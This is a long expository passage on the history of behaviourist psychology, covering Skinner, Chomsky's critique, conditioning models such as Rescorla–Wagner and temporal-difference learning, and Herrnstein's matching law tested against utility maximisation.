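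Tolman's own explanation was that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings, but some of his evidence for this now looks weak. In a 1946 experiment, he and his colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked it and offered 18 paths that fanned out like the rays of the sun. More than a third of the rats chose the one that led most directly to where the food had been. Duvelle and Grieves, in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, combined the later attempts to repeat the experiment and found that the result replicates poorly, with little evidence that rats take such shortcuts. This failure does not affect latent learning, which is a separate finding.

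### Tastes, coins and instincts

Skinner got similar results whether the signal was a lamp or a noise, and whether the response was a peck or a lever press. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, used thirsty rats to test the natural assumption that such choices made little difference in general. They gave the rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click whenever a rat licked it. They then made some of the rats ill, with X-rays or a drug, and gave others an electric shock. Later they tested the flavour separately from the light and click.

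If any cue could become linked to any consequence, both punishments should have made the rats avoid both cues. Instead, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but drank the "bright, noisy" water, and the rats that had received shocks did the reverse. Other experiments showed that rats learn to avoid a taste even when they fall ill hours after drinking, whereas most laboratory conditioning fails if the consequence is delayed by more than a few seconds or minutes. Both results make sense for an animal that has to avoid poisonous food.

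Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper. One referee complained that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a reinforcer, and Garcia observed drily that the referee seemed to think everyone knew how shocks did. He and his colleagues repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. The rats learned to avoid a taste only when it was paired with illness, and a size only when it was paired with shock.

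The original experiment did not rule out, for example, that illness makes rats wary of any strong flavour, whether or not they had tasted it before falling ill. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, the experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied.

The Brelands found a different problem when they tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a metal box. The raccoon had trouble letting go of a single coin. When it had two, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, and it did this more and more even though it got no food for it. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, and at first did so eagerly. After some weeks they began to drop the coins on the way, root at them and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and no longer earned enough food for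 the day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift. Raccoons rub and wash crayfish, and pigs root for food, so the trained animals were drifting towards the way their species handles food, even when it delayed their meals. The Brelands concluded that behaviourists had tacitly assumed that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that all responses are about equally easy to condition to all stimuli. They still considered conditioning useful, but thought that nobody could adequately predict or control a species' behaviour without knowing its instincts and way of life.

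Part of the drift may be conditioning of the kind Ivan Pavlov studied, rather than Skinner's. Pavlov had shown that dogs salivate at a signal that regularly comes before food. A raccoon may similarly come to treat a coin like food if the coin regularly comes before food. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams found an example of this in pigeons. They lit a disc for a few seconds before each delivery of food, but cancelled the food if the bird pecked the disc. Most of the birds kept pecking it and lost many meals.

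### Chomsky on stimuli and reinforcement

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner extended his principles to language. He treated speech as operant behaviour that depends on the speaker's circumstances and on how listeners have responded in the past. He wrote that the laboratory results had been "surprisingly free of species restrictions".

Chomsky argued that Skinner faced a dilemma. If "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" keep the definite meanings they have in an experiment with a rat and a lever, they apply to almost nothing that people say. If they have looser meanings, they only replace ordinary words such as "refer", "want" and "believe", and the experiments are no evidence for claims that use the terms this way.

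If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting controlled the response. If she had said instead that it clashed with the wallpaper, hung too low, or reminded her of a camping trip, he would have had to name a different property for each remark. We can identify the stimulus only after hearing the remark, so we can't use it to predict the remark. Skinner also held that a proper noun is a response under the control of a particular person or thing, but Chomsky had often said "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever having encountered either.

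Skinner measured the strength of a spoken response partly by its speed, pitch, loudness and repetition. Chomsky pointed out that, on this measure, the strongest response to a friend's prized painting would be to shriek "Beautiful!" repeatedly and without delay, but that a long silence followed by a murmur might please the friend just as much.

Reinforcement lost its meaning in the same way. In the laboratory a reinforcer might be a food pellet, but in *Verbal Behavior* it can be the pleasure a child takes in imitating an aeroplane, or the effect of a book on people who read it centuries after its author wrote it. Chomsky concluded that saying a person finds something reinforcing only means that she likes it, wants it or hopes for it. Hodgson makes much the same complaint about utility.

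Even in the laboratory, Skinner's basic law seems true by definition. It states that a response becomes stronger when a reinforcer follows it, but a reinforcer is defined as whatever makes a response stronger. In 1950, the psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a way to make the law testable. Once we have seen that food strengthens one response, we can predict that it will strengthen others, and that prediction could be false.

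David Premack went further and predicted what would act as a reinforcer before he saw it work. He proposed that an activity an animal is more inclined to do will reinforce one it is less inclined to do. In 1962 he reported that thirsty rats would run more in a wheel if running allowed them to drink, and that rats with plenty of water but little access to the wheel would drink more if drinking allowed them to run. This answers the charge of circularity for rats, but nobody had done the equivalent for most of the examples in *Verbal Behavior*.

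Chomsky also rejected Skinner's claim that parents have to shape a child's speech with careful reinforcement. Children of immigrants often learn a new language fluently from other children in the street, while their parents struggle with it despite trying hard. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that the parents they studied tended to approve of true statements even when the grammar was wrong. A girl who said of her mother "He a girl" was told that she was right. Parents do correct grammar in subtler ways, such as repeating a faulty sentence in a better form. Children therefore get more help than Brown and Hanlon's result suggests, though not the careful reinforcement that Skinner described.

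### MacCorquodale's reply

Skinner did not answer the review. In a lecture excerpted on the B. F. Skinner Foundation's page for *Verbal Behavior*, he said that he received it as a 55-page typescript in 1958, read about six pages, decided that it missed the point, and stopped. In another excerpt from the foundation, he admitted that he was no doubt shirking a responsibility and welcomed the answer that Kenneth MacCorquodale published in 1970 in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*.

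MacCorquodale argued that *Verbal Behavior* offers the hypothesis that speech obeys the laws psychologists have found for other behaviour. Nobody had tested this properly on speech, but that did not make it false. He also complained that much of Chomsky's review attacked other psychologists' doctrines, such as the theory that reinforcement works by reducing a drive. Chomsky had noted in passing that Skinner rejected that theory.

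On the painting, MacCorquodale replied that a stimulus makes some remarks more likely but does not force a particular one. What the viewer says also depends on other conditions, such as who is listening. An experimenter could vary these conditions one at a time to find out which matter, so what controls a remark is an empirical question, even when we can't answer it for a casual remark in a gallery.

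Behaviourists have run some tests of this kind. Skinner distinguished requests from descriptions by their causes: a child says "juice" as a request because she wants juice, and as a description because she sees some. If these are separate operants, a child who learns a phrase in one use may not be able to produce it in the other. In 1985 Judy Lamarre and James Holland taught preschool children to say "on the left" and "on the right" either to describe where an object was or to ask someone to put it there. At first, children who learned one use generally did not produce the other. Skinner's distinction led to a rather surprising prediction, and some therapists who work with autistic children still teach requests and descriptions separately because of it.

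MacCorquodale therefore showed that Skinner's approach to language could be tested and that Chomsky had not refuted it. But a few successes with short phrases leave most of language unexplained. By the age of four or five, children can produce and understand countless sentences they have never heard before, and Skinner's followers had no comparably precise account of how they do it.

### A slow decline

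Behaviourism remained active through the 1960s, although many popular accounts date its overthrow by a "cognitive revolution" to about 1960 and treat Chomsky's review as decisive. Behaviourists founded the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* in 1958 and the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis* in 1968, nine years after the review appeared. Mills (1998), in *Control*, places the heyday of behavioural science in the 1950s and 1960s. The review is still famous, and the journal *Language* reprinted it in 2024.

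Richard Robins, Samuel Gosling and Kenneth Craik (1999) also examined keywords in articles and dissertations, and citations in psychology's leading general journals. They found that cognitive psychology rose steadily over several decades, while behavioural psychology declined gradually from about the 1970s. Patrick Friman and colleagues (1993) counted citations to the leading specialist journals between 1979 and 1988. Citations to the cognitive journals rose, but those to the behavioural journals remained strong. The two studies partly disagree because a school can disappear from general journals while its members continue to cite one another.

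Behaviourism may also have been less dominant before its decline than the word "revolution" implies. In 2020 Michiel Braat and colleagues analysed the records of 119,278 papers published in American psychology journals between 1920 and 1970. They concluded that the standard story of behaviourism's rise and fall needs revising, and that asking whether it was the dominant school is misleading because psychology had many fields that developed differently.

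In *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, Delmore disputes the account philosophers and psychologists often give of Tolman's 1948 article on cognitive maps, in which he renounced behaviourism and so heralded the new psychology. Delmore argues that this account reads later ideas back into the article.

According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, the deepest reason for behaviourism's decline was its refusal to explain behaviour by how people and animals represent their surroundings. For example, a person's history of enjoying ice cream won't affect how she responds to what is in front of her unless she recognises it as ice cream. The psychologist John Staddon, who trained in Harvard's pigeon laboratory, also blames Skinner himself. He considers Skinner's methods and findings possibly the most important developments in twentieth-century psychology, but thinks that Skinner's simplistic philosophy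 and hasty applications to education, law and parenthood held back the science.

Behaviourism grew in applied work even though it lost its place in academic psychology. The main American certifying body for behaviour analysts, most of whom work with autistic people, had certified a few dozen at the higher level by the end of 1999. By 2023 the number was above 60,000. Behaviourist methods also survive among psychologists who reject the name. Mills argues that American psychologists learn to think behaviouristically from their first undergraduate courses, usually without realising it, and Staddon regards much cognitive theory as perfectly behaviouristic.

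### Learning from surprise

The most influential later work on conditioning came from experiments like Pavlov's. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin gave rats 16 trials in which a noise came before a shock. He then gave them eight trials in which the noise and a light came together before the shock. Other rats had only these eight trials. Finally, he turned on the light alone while the rats were pressing a lever for food, to see how far fear would interrupt them.

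Kamin divided the number of presses during the light by the total during the light and an equal period before it. A result of 0.5 means the light had no effect, and 0 means the rats stopped pressing completely. The rats that had only the joint trials scored 0.05. Those that had first learned about the noise scored 0.45, so they hardly feared the light, although it had come before a shock just as often. Kamin called this blocking, and suggested that animals learn only when an event surprises them. These rats already expected a shock when they heard the noise.

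In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into an equation:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a signal and the outcome, and ΔV is its change on one trial. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the total strength of all the signals present. The term in brackets is therefore the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. α and β set the speed of learning, where α depends on how noticeable the signal is and β depends on the outcome.

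Let λ be 1 and αβ be 0.2 for both signals. In the first phase, the noise gains 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2 on the first trial and 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16 on the second. After 16 trials its strength is about 0.97. The light's gains in the joint trials then depend on what the rats have already learned:

| | Strength of the noise before the joint trials | Light's gain on the first joint trial | Light's strength after eight joint trials |
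|---|---|---|---|
| Learned about the noise first | 0.97 | 0.2 × (1 − 0.97) ≈ 0.006 | about 0.01 |
| Joint trials only | 0 | 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2 | about 0.49 |

The equation also makes a surprising prediction. Suppose an experimenter trains the noise and the light separately until each has a strength of 1, then presents them together before the usual shock. The rats expect 2 and get 1, so each signal's strength changes by 0.2 × (1 − 2) = −0.2. Fear of each should fall even though a shock still follows every time, and Rescorla and others found that it does.

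The rule also wrongly implies that the association gradually disappears if the shocks stop. Pavlov had already seen responses return after a rest without further training, so some of the old learning must have remained. Blocking is also less dependable than textbooks suggest. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments with rats and mice that failed to produce it.

### Temporal differences and dopamine

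Rescorla and Wagner treated each trial as a single event, so their rule does not predict when, within a trial, an animal expects food. In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, which revises expectations from moment to moment. The prediction error at time t is

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here s is the current situation, V(s) the total future reward the learner expects from it, and r any reward that arrives at the next step. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. After each step, the learner adds a fraction of δ to V(sₜ). A positive error means things have turned out better than expected, because a reward arrived or because the new situation leads the learner to expect one.

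Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time, and a monkey receives juice worth 1 a second later. With γ at 1, the errors are:

| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | 1 |
| After learning, juice arrives | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice arrives | 1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz had recorded the activity of monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In a 1997 article in *Science*, he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the neurons' firing was very much like the errors in this table. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. After training, they fired at the signal and not at the juice, and if the juice failed to come, they briefly stopped firing when it was due.

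Later experiments tested whether these dopamine signals cause learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues repeated Kamin's design with sugar water instead of shocks. In the joint trials, they artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the expected sugar water arrived. The rats then learned about the second signal, which blocking would normally have prevented. The theory predicts this result if the neurons supply the missing surprise.

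Since 2022 neuroscientists have disputed this account. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues in Vijay Namboodiri's group proposed that when something important happens, an animal looks back at what came before it and works out the likely cause. On their theory, dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, they gave mice drops of sugar water at random times. Under the standard theory, the dopamine response to each drop should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place, but it grew.

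Lechen Qian and colleagues defended the older theory, temporal-difference learning, in 2025. They trained mice to expect a reward after a smell and then gave them extra rewards. Dopamine responses to the smell fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a second smell signalled them. They showed that the older theory can produce this result if the model represents the mice's situation properly, and that the rival theory does not. Defenders of the older theory have some freedom to choose that representation after seeing the data, so the dispute is likely to continue.

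Neither theory returns to Skinner's view, since both explain behaviour by what the brain expects or infers. Researchers also still accept part of the older stimulus–response theory that Tolman opposed. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes how that theory compared the brain to a telephone switchboard connecting sensations to movements. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested for such connections in the early 1980s. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with illness away from the lever. Rats with moderate training pressed less when they returned to the lever, as if they knew what pressing would bring. After much longer training, rats tended to go on pressing, as the switchboard theory predicts.

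### Refuted, restricted, absorbed or abandoned

"Superseded" can mean several things, and different parts of Skinner's programme met different fates.

Experiments refuted some fairly definite behaviourist claims. Garcia and Koelling's findings with rats contradict the assumption that any cue can be linked to any consequence equally easily, and the Brelands' findings with pigs and raccoons contradict the assumption that a species' instincts hardly matter. Skinner often wrote as if these assumptions were safe, but his basic principle of reinforcement does not depend on them.

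Other findings remain true within a narrower range. The schedule patterns are still reliable in pigeons, but they do not extend to all people. In the 1980s, Fergus Lowe, Richard Bentall and Alan Beasty found that babies on fixed-interval schedules paused after each reward and then sped up, much as pigeons do. Children of five and over, like adults, often responded at a steady high rate or only a few times in each interval. Language may explain the difference, because people who can talk can tell themselves what the rule is and act on it.

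Later theorists absorbed the principle of reinforcement. A program that uses temporal-difference learning to choose its actions will press a lever more often if food follows, which was Skinner's basic result. Temporal-difference learning also predicts blocking, but it relies on an internal expectation, which Skinner had considered unnecessary.

Finally, most researchers simply abandoned some parts of the programme. No single experiment could refute Skinner's rule against explaining behaviour by inner states, because the rule was advice about how to do psychology, but psychologists who ignored it could more easily explain latent learning and much else. Most linguists gave up on *Verbal Behavior* without testing it. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* cites Meehl's observation that psychological theories tend to fade because researchers lose interest, and infers that a behaviourism that took account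 of its critics might recover. The Twin Oaks community in Virginia began as an attempt to live by the plan for a society in Skinner's novel *Walden Two* (1948), but it too has since moved away from his ideas.

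## Maximising against matching: the two theories tested on the same choices

Skinner's pigeons usually had one disc to peck. His Harvard colleague Herrnstein gave pigeons two discs to see how they would divide their pecks, and arrived at a law that competes directly with utility maximisation. In his 1990 article, he argued that this law predicts some choices better than rational-agent theory does, in both people and pigeons.

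### The matching law and melioration

In the standard experiment, each disc has its own variable-interval schedule, and each meal waits until the pigeon pecks for it. Herrnstein reported in 1961 that the share of pecks a pigeon gave to each disc was close to the share of its meals that came from that disc. This is the matching law:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the rates of pecking on the two discs, and R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the discs deliver meals. If a pigeon gets 40 meals an hour from the left disc and 20 from the right, it should make two-thirds of its pecks on the left. The average number of meals per peck is then the same on both discs. Herrnstein counts several hundred experiments, mostly on animals, that roughly fit the law once researchers allow for differences in the rewards and in the form of the responses. The law belongs to Skinner's tradition because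 it connects behaviour to reinforcement without mentioning what the animal wants or expects.

Herrnstein and William Vaughan explained matching by a simpler process, melioration, in which an animal shifts its behaviour towards whichever option currently has the higher average return. Suppose the pigeon starts by spending half its time on each disc. In an hour it collects 40 meals from the left disc and 20 from the right. That is 80 meals per hour spent on the left and 40 per hour spent on the right, so it shifts towards the left. Because the meals wait to be collected, it still gets about 40 and 20 after the shift. When it spends two-thirds of its time on the left, each disc yields about 60 meals per hour spent on it, and the pigeon stops shifting.

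A maximiser would do much the same. *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands on Neural Computation* points out that even the poorer disc is worth an occasional peck, because food may be waiting, and that matching is optimal or nearly so on such schedules. The best-known evidence for the matching law therefore doesn't count against maximisation. To test between the theories, researchers need choices where the two predictions differ.

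### Lobs and passing shots

Herrnstein's tennis example is such a choice. A player whose opponent has come to the net can hit a lob over his head or a passing shot beside him. Both work better as a surprise, but surprise matters more for lobs. If p is the share of lobs the player has been hitting, her chances of winning the point are:

- 0.9 − 0.8p with a lob
- 0.3 + 0.1p with a passing shot

When Herrnstein put the problem to people, most said they would use whichever shot was working better and switch when the other overtook it. This strategy, called melioration, settles at p = 2/3, where the two shots work equally well and the player wins 0.367 points per shot.

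To maximise her points, she should look at the average over both shots:

p(0.9 − 0.8p) + (1 − p)(0.3 + 0.1p) = 0.3 + 0.7p − 0.9p²

This is highest at p = 0.39, where she wins 0.436 points per shot, or about seven more in every hundred. Her lobs then succeed 59% of the time and her passing shots only 34%. Lobbing more would still lower her overall success rate, even though lobs succeed more often, because each extra lob makes all her lobs less surprising. Herrnstein found that nobody spotted the problem unprompted, and that many people were still puzzled after he explained it.

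The example assumes an opponent who has no strategy of his own and expects lobs exactly as often as he has been getting them. A cleverer opponent who noticed that she lobs 39% of the time could prepare for a lob every time and hold her to 0.39 × 0.1 + 0.61 × 0.4 = 0.28 points per shot. Against opponents like that, equal success rates are a sign of good play, as in the minimax theory of tennis serves. But melioration also predicts equal success rates, so the ones Walker and Wooders found at Wimbledon do not show whether the servers were maximising or just favouring whichever side had been working.

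### Earning less by choosing the better option

Herrnstein, Vaughan and Drazen Prelec built a similar trap in the laboratory. A volunteer earned a few cents each time she pressed either of two keys, and had to wait after each press before pressing again. The wait was 2 + 4s seconds after key 1 and 4 + 4s seconds after key 2, where s was the share of her last ten presses that were on key 1. Pressing key 1 made the immediate wait two seconds shorter, but it also added 0.4 seconds to each of the ten waits for which that press counted, or four seconds in total. Someone who always pressed key 2 would wait four seconds each time, while someone who always pressed key 1 would wait six and earn two-thirds as much in the same time.

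After 100 practice presses, 17 people played for ten minutes. They knew that they should complete as many presses as possible, but not how the waits worked. None maximised, and all but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2. More than 40% chose key 1 for at least nine in ten presses. Some played for several further sessions, with no systematic change.

Pigeons lost even more in an experiment that Gene Heyman and Herrnstein published in 1986. The pigeons chose between two options, each with its own clock for scheduling meals. The first option's clock ran all the time, and its meals waited until the pigeon collected them. The second option's clock ran only while the pigeon was choosing that option. The best plan was to spend most of the time on the second option and visit the first just often enough to collect the meals that were due. In one condition, two pigeons began close to the best possible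 food rate, spending a quarter or less of their time on the first option. Over several weeks of daily sessions they drifted towards the first option, as melioration predicts, and lost more than a third of their food. Over the whole experiment, the pigeons would have got more food by choosing at random.

This is strong evidence against the claim that animals maximise food, because the birds had weeks of practice and moved away from the better plan. Herrnstein also cites Alasdair Houston's field study of pied wagtails near Oxford, which spend too much time at a food source that needs only occasional visits.

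### Three lotteries

In another example, about waiting, Herrnstein asks people to imagine winning three lotteries in turn, each offering a choice of prizes. A Federal Reserve bank holds the money and a bonded courier delivers it, so nobody needs to worry about being paid.

1. $100 tomorrow, or $115 a week later.
2. $100 tomorrow, or $140,000 a year later.
3. $100 in 52 weeks, or $115 in 53 weeks.

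A fair proportion of people take the $100 in the first lottery. Everyone takes the $140,000 in the second, and most of those who took the $100 in the first take the $115 in the third.

Standard economic models use exponential discounting, under which each week of delay reduces a payment's value by the same percentage. Someone who prefers $100 now to $115 in a week must have a discount rate above 15% a week. Even at 15%, $140,000 in 52 weeks is worth $140,000 / 1.15⁵² = $97.69 now, so she should prefer $100 now to that as well.

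On the hyperbolic curve that Mazeika and colleagues found in language models, where a payment's value is divided by (1 + kt), the discount rate instead falls as the delay grows. With t in weeks and k at 0.25, the rate is 25% for the first week but under 2% for a week that starts a year from now. The table shows what each prize is worth today to the two kinds of discounter, if we treat tomorrow as today:

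| Lottery | Exponential, at 16% a week | Hyperbolic, with k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 against $99.14 | $100 against $92 |
| 2 | $100 against $62 | $100 against $10,000 |
| 3 | 4.45 cents against 4.41 cents | $7.14 against $8.07 |

The exponential discounter takes the $100 every time. The hyperbolic discounter makes the choices that Herrnstein describes.

In the third lottery, most people chose to wait an extra week for $15. This contradicts the defence some people gave of their choices, that another $15 isn't worth an extra week's wait, whereas another $139,900 is. Herrnstein sees the same pattern in people who would order a sensible dinner for tomorrow but can't resist the cake in front of them. He had observed the lottery choices only informally, with imaginary money. Most of the evidence for the curve comes from experiments on delayed rewards, which are interpreted on the assumption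 that the subjects obey the matching law. In 1967, Shin-Ho Chung and Herrnstein found that pigeons divided their pecks roughly in inverse proportion to the delays before food. By that rule, food after two seconds was worth twice as much as food after four, but food after 20 seconds only 10% more than food after 22.

Herrnstein writes that nothing in rational choice theory can explain the inconsistency, which is true of the version with a fixed discount rate. But a theorist could drop the fixed rate and keep the rest, because the three choices all maximise value on the hyperbolic curve and so satisfy completeness and transitivity. However, someone who chose the $115 will predictably switch back to the $100 as the year passes. A theorist who assumes consistent preferences must then either treat her as a series of different agents or accept that she doesn't have a single set of preferences over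 time.

### Attempts to derive matching from maximisation

Economists and some behavioural psychologists tried to explain the matching law as a result of maximising. In 1981 Howard Rachlin, Raymond Battalio, John Kagel and Leonard Green argued that an animal chooses the best available combination of activities, including rest, and that a schedule, like a budget, determines which combinations are available. An animal that maximises in this way would match on certain schedules.

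The mathematics supports them for two interval schedules. Suppose a pigeon pecks b times a minute, at random moments, on a schedule with an average interval of d minutes. Its food rate is about b / (db + 1), which gives these returns:

| Schedule | Average food per peck | Extra food from one more peck |
|---|---|---|
| Variable interval of d minutes | 1 / (db + 1) | 1 / (db + 1)² |
| Variable ratio of N pecks | 1 / N | 1 / N |

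A maximiser pecks so that the figure in the right-hand column is the same for both discs, since otherwise it could gain by moving a peck from one disc to the other. A matcher pecks so that the figure in the middle column is the same for both. With two interval schedules, the right-hand figure is the square of the middle one, so equalising either across the discs also equalises the other.

The two rules differ when one disc is on an interval schedule and the other is on a ratio schedule. If the ratio is 100, a maximiser pecks the interval disc until the return from one more peck, 1 / (db + 1)², falls to 1/100. Its average return there is 1/10, so it makes ten pecks per meal on the interval disc and 100 on the ratio disc. A matcher would make the same number per meal on both. Prelec (1982) used results like this to argue that animals hardly respond to the return from one more peck. In a 1979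 experiment by Herrnstein and Heyman, pigeons favoured the ratio disc by a factor of only about two. When the researchers measured time instead of pecks, the pigeons slightly favoured the interval disc.

Prelec also used the example of a pigeon that pecked 72 times a minute on an interval schedule averaging 5.4 minutes. It earned one meal per 390 pecks on average, but an extra peck brought it less than 1/150,000 of a meal. If it was a maximiser, it should have pecked at least as fast on a schedule that required 150,000 pecks per meal, or about 35 hours of continuous pecking. Kagel, Battalio and Green, in *Matching versus maximizing*, replied that the reasoning was flawed, and presented data that they thought favoured maximisation. One of their objections was that such rare meals could not make up for so much pecking. Prelec agreed that no pigeon would work for so little, but asked why the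 bird accepted the same tiny return for an extra peck on the interval schedule. A matching pigeon would peck that fast on a schedule that required about 400 pecks per meal, which is much more plausible.

A theorist can still save maximisation by choosing a suitable utility function. Prelec (1983), in *The Empirical Claims of Maximization Theory*, describes how his critics did this. They included a penalty for pecking that rose with the number of pecks, which is reasonable, but they applied it to each disc separately. If the penalty is the square of the number of pecks, ten pecks on each disc give a total penalty of 100 + 100 = 200, while 20 on one disc give 400. This amounts to giving the pigeon a taste for dividing its pecks evenly, and a strong enough taste can explain any division between an even split and the one that earns the most food. Prelec asked why anyone should expect pigeons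 to have such a taste.

The matching law needed adjustments too. Kagel and colleagues complained that the observed bias towards the ratio disc was an unexplained free parameter. Prelec suggested that pigeons peck ratio discs in faster bursts, so that pecks on the two discs are not comparable units. He added that some basic assumptions about matching might need revising if this proved false.

Maximisation theory did better in one experiment. On an ordinary interval schedule, a pigeon can rest while the time to its next meal runs down. Green, Rachlin and Hanson, in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, argued that the value of this leisure had confounded the earlier tests. They made the interval depend on the number of pecks instead of time, so that resting no longer helped, and the pigeons favoured the ratio disc, as maximisation predicts. Prelec calculated that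 pigeons that fully maximised would have favoured it by factors of about four to nine, but he did not find such preferences in the data. Ten years later, Herrnstein and Prelec themselves described the result as falling between the two theories.

Maximisation also works well when animals choose between different goods. In the 1970s, Kagel, Battalio and their colleagues gave rats a fixed number of lever presses a day to spend on root beer and Tom Collins mix. They raised the price of one drink, lowered the price of the other, and adjusted the number of presses to leave each rat just enough for its old mixture. The rats bought more of the cheaper drink, as consistent shoppers would. Prelec conceded that the simple matching law does not cover choices between unlike rewards, such as food and water. Economists can describe such choices by how far one good substitutes for another. But Rachlin, Green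 and colleagues, in *Economic demand theory and psychological studies of choice*, regard demand theory less as a psychological theory than as a definition of utility. If so, it makes predictions that could prove wrong about rats or human shoppers only once somebody has specified what they value.

### When people maximise

Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) found in *Utility Maximization and Melioration* that people do not always meliorate. They replaced the keys with a "money machine" on a computer screen, which dropped a coin from one of two hoppers at each press. In one version, every coin was worth a cent, and one hopper always dropped its coin two seconds faster than the other, but choosing it slowed both hoppers down. In the other version, both hoppers dropped coins at the same speed, and one always paid 0.3 cents more, but choosing it reduced the value of the coins from both.

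People faced the same trap in both cases, but they chose the tempting hopper almost 80% of the time when it saved time and only about 30% when it paid more. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that people can track a printed number more easily than a delay. People also did better when the payoffs depended on fewer past choices. This fits the view that melioration often results from failing to notice how choices affect later payoffs.

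To test whether information would stop people meliorating, the researchers returned to using delays and divided 36 people into three groups. The first group got no hint. The second learned that repeatedly choosing one option might change the speed of both. The third learned which option speeded both up and which slowed both down. By the last third of the session, the groups were choosing the slowing option 86%, 73% and 40% of the time, respectively. Even with the strong hint, only three of the 12 people came close to maximising, and two still meliorated. Some people who ignored the hint said they did not believe it, or that their own results had led them to doubt it. In the second group, people meliorated more as the session went on.

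Herrnstein and colleagues concluded that melioration is "clearly inadequate" as a general theory of human choice, since people avoid drugs for fear of addiction and go hungry to enjoy their dinner. The researchers therefore introduced μ, the weight a person gives to the indirect effects of her choices. A pure meliorator has a μ of 0 and a maximiser has a μ of 1. In the two-key experiment, key 1 saves two seconds now but adds four seconds to later waits, so it looks attractive to anyone for whom 4μ is less than 2. If researchers could choose μ after seeing the results, they could fit any mixture of the two patterns. μ is useful only if they can say in advance what raises or lowers it, which these experiments began to investigate.

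### Melioration as reasonable learning

Later researchers have repeatedly found melioration in a similar task, the Harvard game. Tunney and Shanks (2002), in *A re-examination of melioration and rational choice*, used a version in which one option paid more on each trial but the other paid more over all trials. Neth, Sims and Gray, in *Melioration Dominates Maximization*, told players how much they could expect to earn and the most they could earn, but players still made poor choices. *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours* (2018) largely replicated the earlier behaviour in an extension of the game.

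Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, accept the finding but deny that it shows irrationality. In their version, 12 students made 800 choices between two buttons, and each choice won either two cents or nothing. If n of the last ten choices had been on the better button, the chance of winning was

- (2/3) × n/10 on the better button
- 1/3 + (2/3) × n/10 on the tempting button.

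Always pressing the better button would earn $10.67 on average, and always pressing the tempting one would earn $5.33. The students averaged $7.72. Seven favoured the tempting button more than chance would explain, and three favoured the better one.

The students did not know that their last ten choices mattered. A student who suspected it would still face 1,024 possible sequences and have to discover that only the number of presses on each button counted. Sims and colleagues programmed an ideal learner that used probability theory to update the probabilities of many possible rules, and ran it on each student's choices and winnings. Halfway through the session, about half the students had seen evidence from which the ideal learner would have calculated that always pressing the tempting button was best. A learner that pressed the buttons equally often at random would need more than 20,000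 choices, or nearly 24 hours in the laboratory, to find out that this was wrong.

When the program played the game itself, it also favoured the tempting button, although it was trying to earn as much as possible in the long run. It learned faster when the payoffs depended on five past choices instead of ten, or when a signal showed the current state of the game. Both changes also help people. The uncertainty explanation therefore accounts for the students' mistakes and also predicts when people will make fewer of them.

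It depends, however, on what the learner believes at the start. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that a learner inclined towards the true rule would do better, and that people tend to expect simple linear relationships. They also did not test whether the students explored well. Their ideal learner could discover the true rule within about 800 choices if it tended to repeat its last choice, since long runs on one button reveal that button's effects. Nothing in the game suggests trying this, but Herrnstein's strong hint almost does, because a person who knows that repeatedly choosing one option speeds up both can choose it 20 times in a row and see what happens. Nine people had this hint and still did not come close to maximising, and their melioration is harder to explain as reasonable ignorance.

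The results with pigeons might have a similar explanation, since weeks of sessions may not be enough for a bird to learn how its choices affect its food. Sims and colleagues do not claim that their analysis covers habits such as smoking, which many people continue despite knowing the consequences.

### Where the theories agree and part

Maximising and melioration predict the same choice whenever an option's payoff doesn't depend on how often it is chosen. Both theories predict that someone offered $5 or $10 will take the $10, and that a pigeon with two ratio schedules will settle on the one that needs fewer pecks. Herrnstein and colleagues think that economics has succeeded in the laboratory mostly in situations like these, or in ones where people can easily take the effects of their choices into account. Such successes don't favour either theory.

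The two theories' predictions differ when choosing an option changes how rewarding it or the alternatives will be later. Herrnstein considers this normal in everyday life, where caviar becomes ordinary if we eat it every night and long evenings at the office make family life less rewarding. People become alcoholics or workaholics through many small choices, each of which may have little effect by itself, rather than through a single decision. He argues that we can't use rational-agent theory to work out when it will fail as a description. Melioration predicts that it will fail when the option with the higher current return is not the one that produces the highest total.

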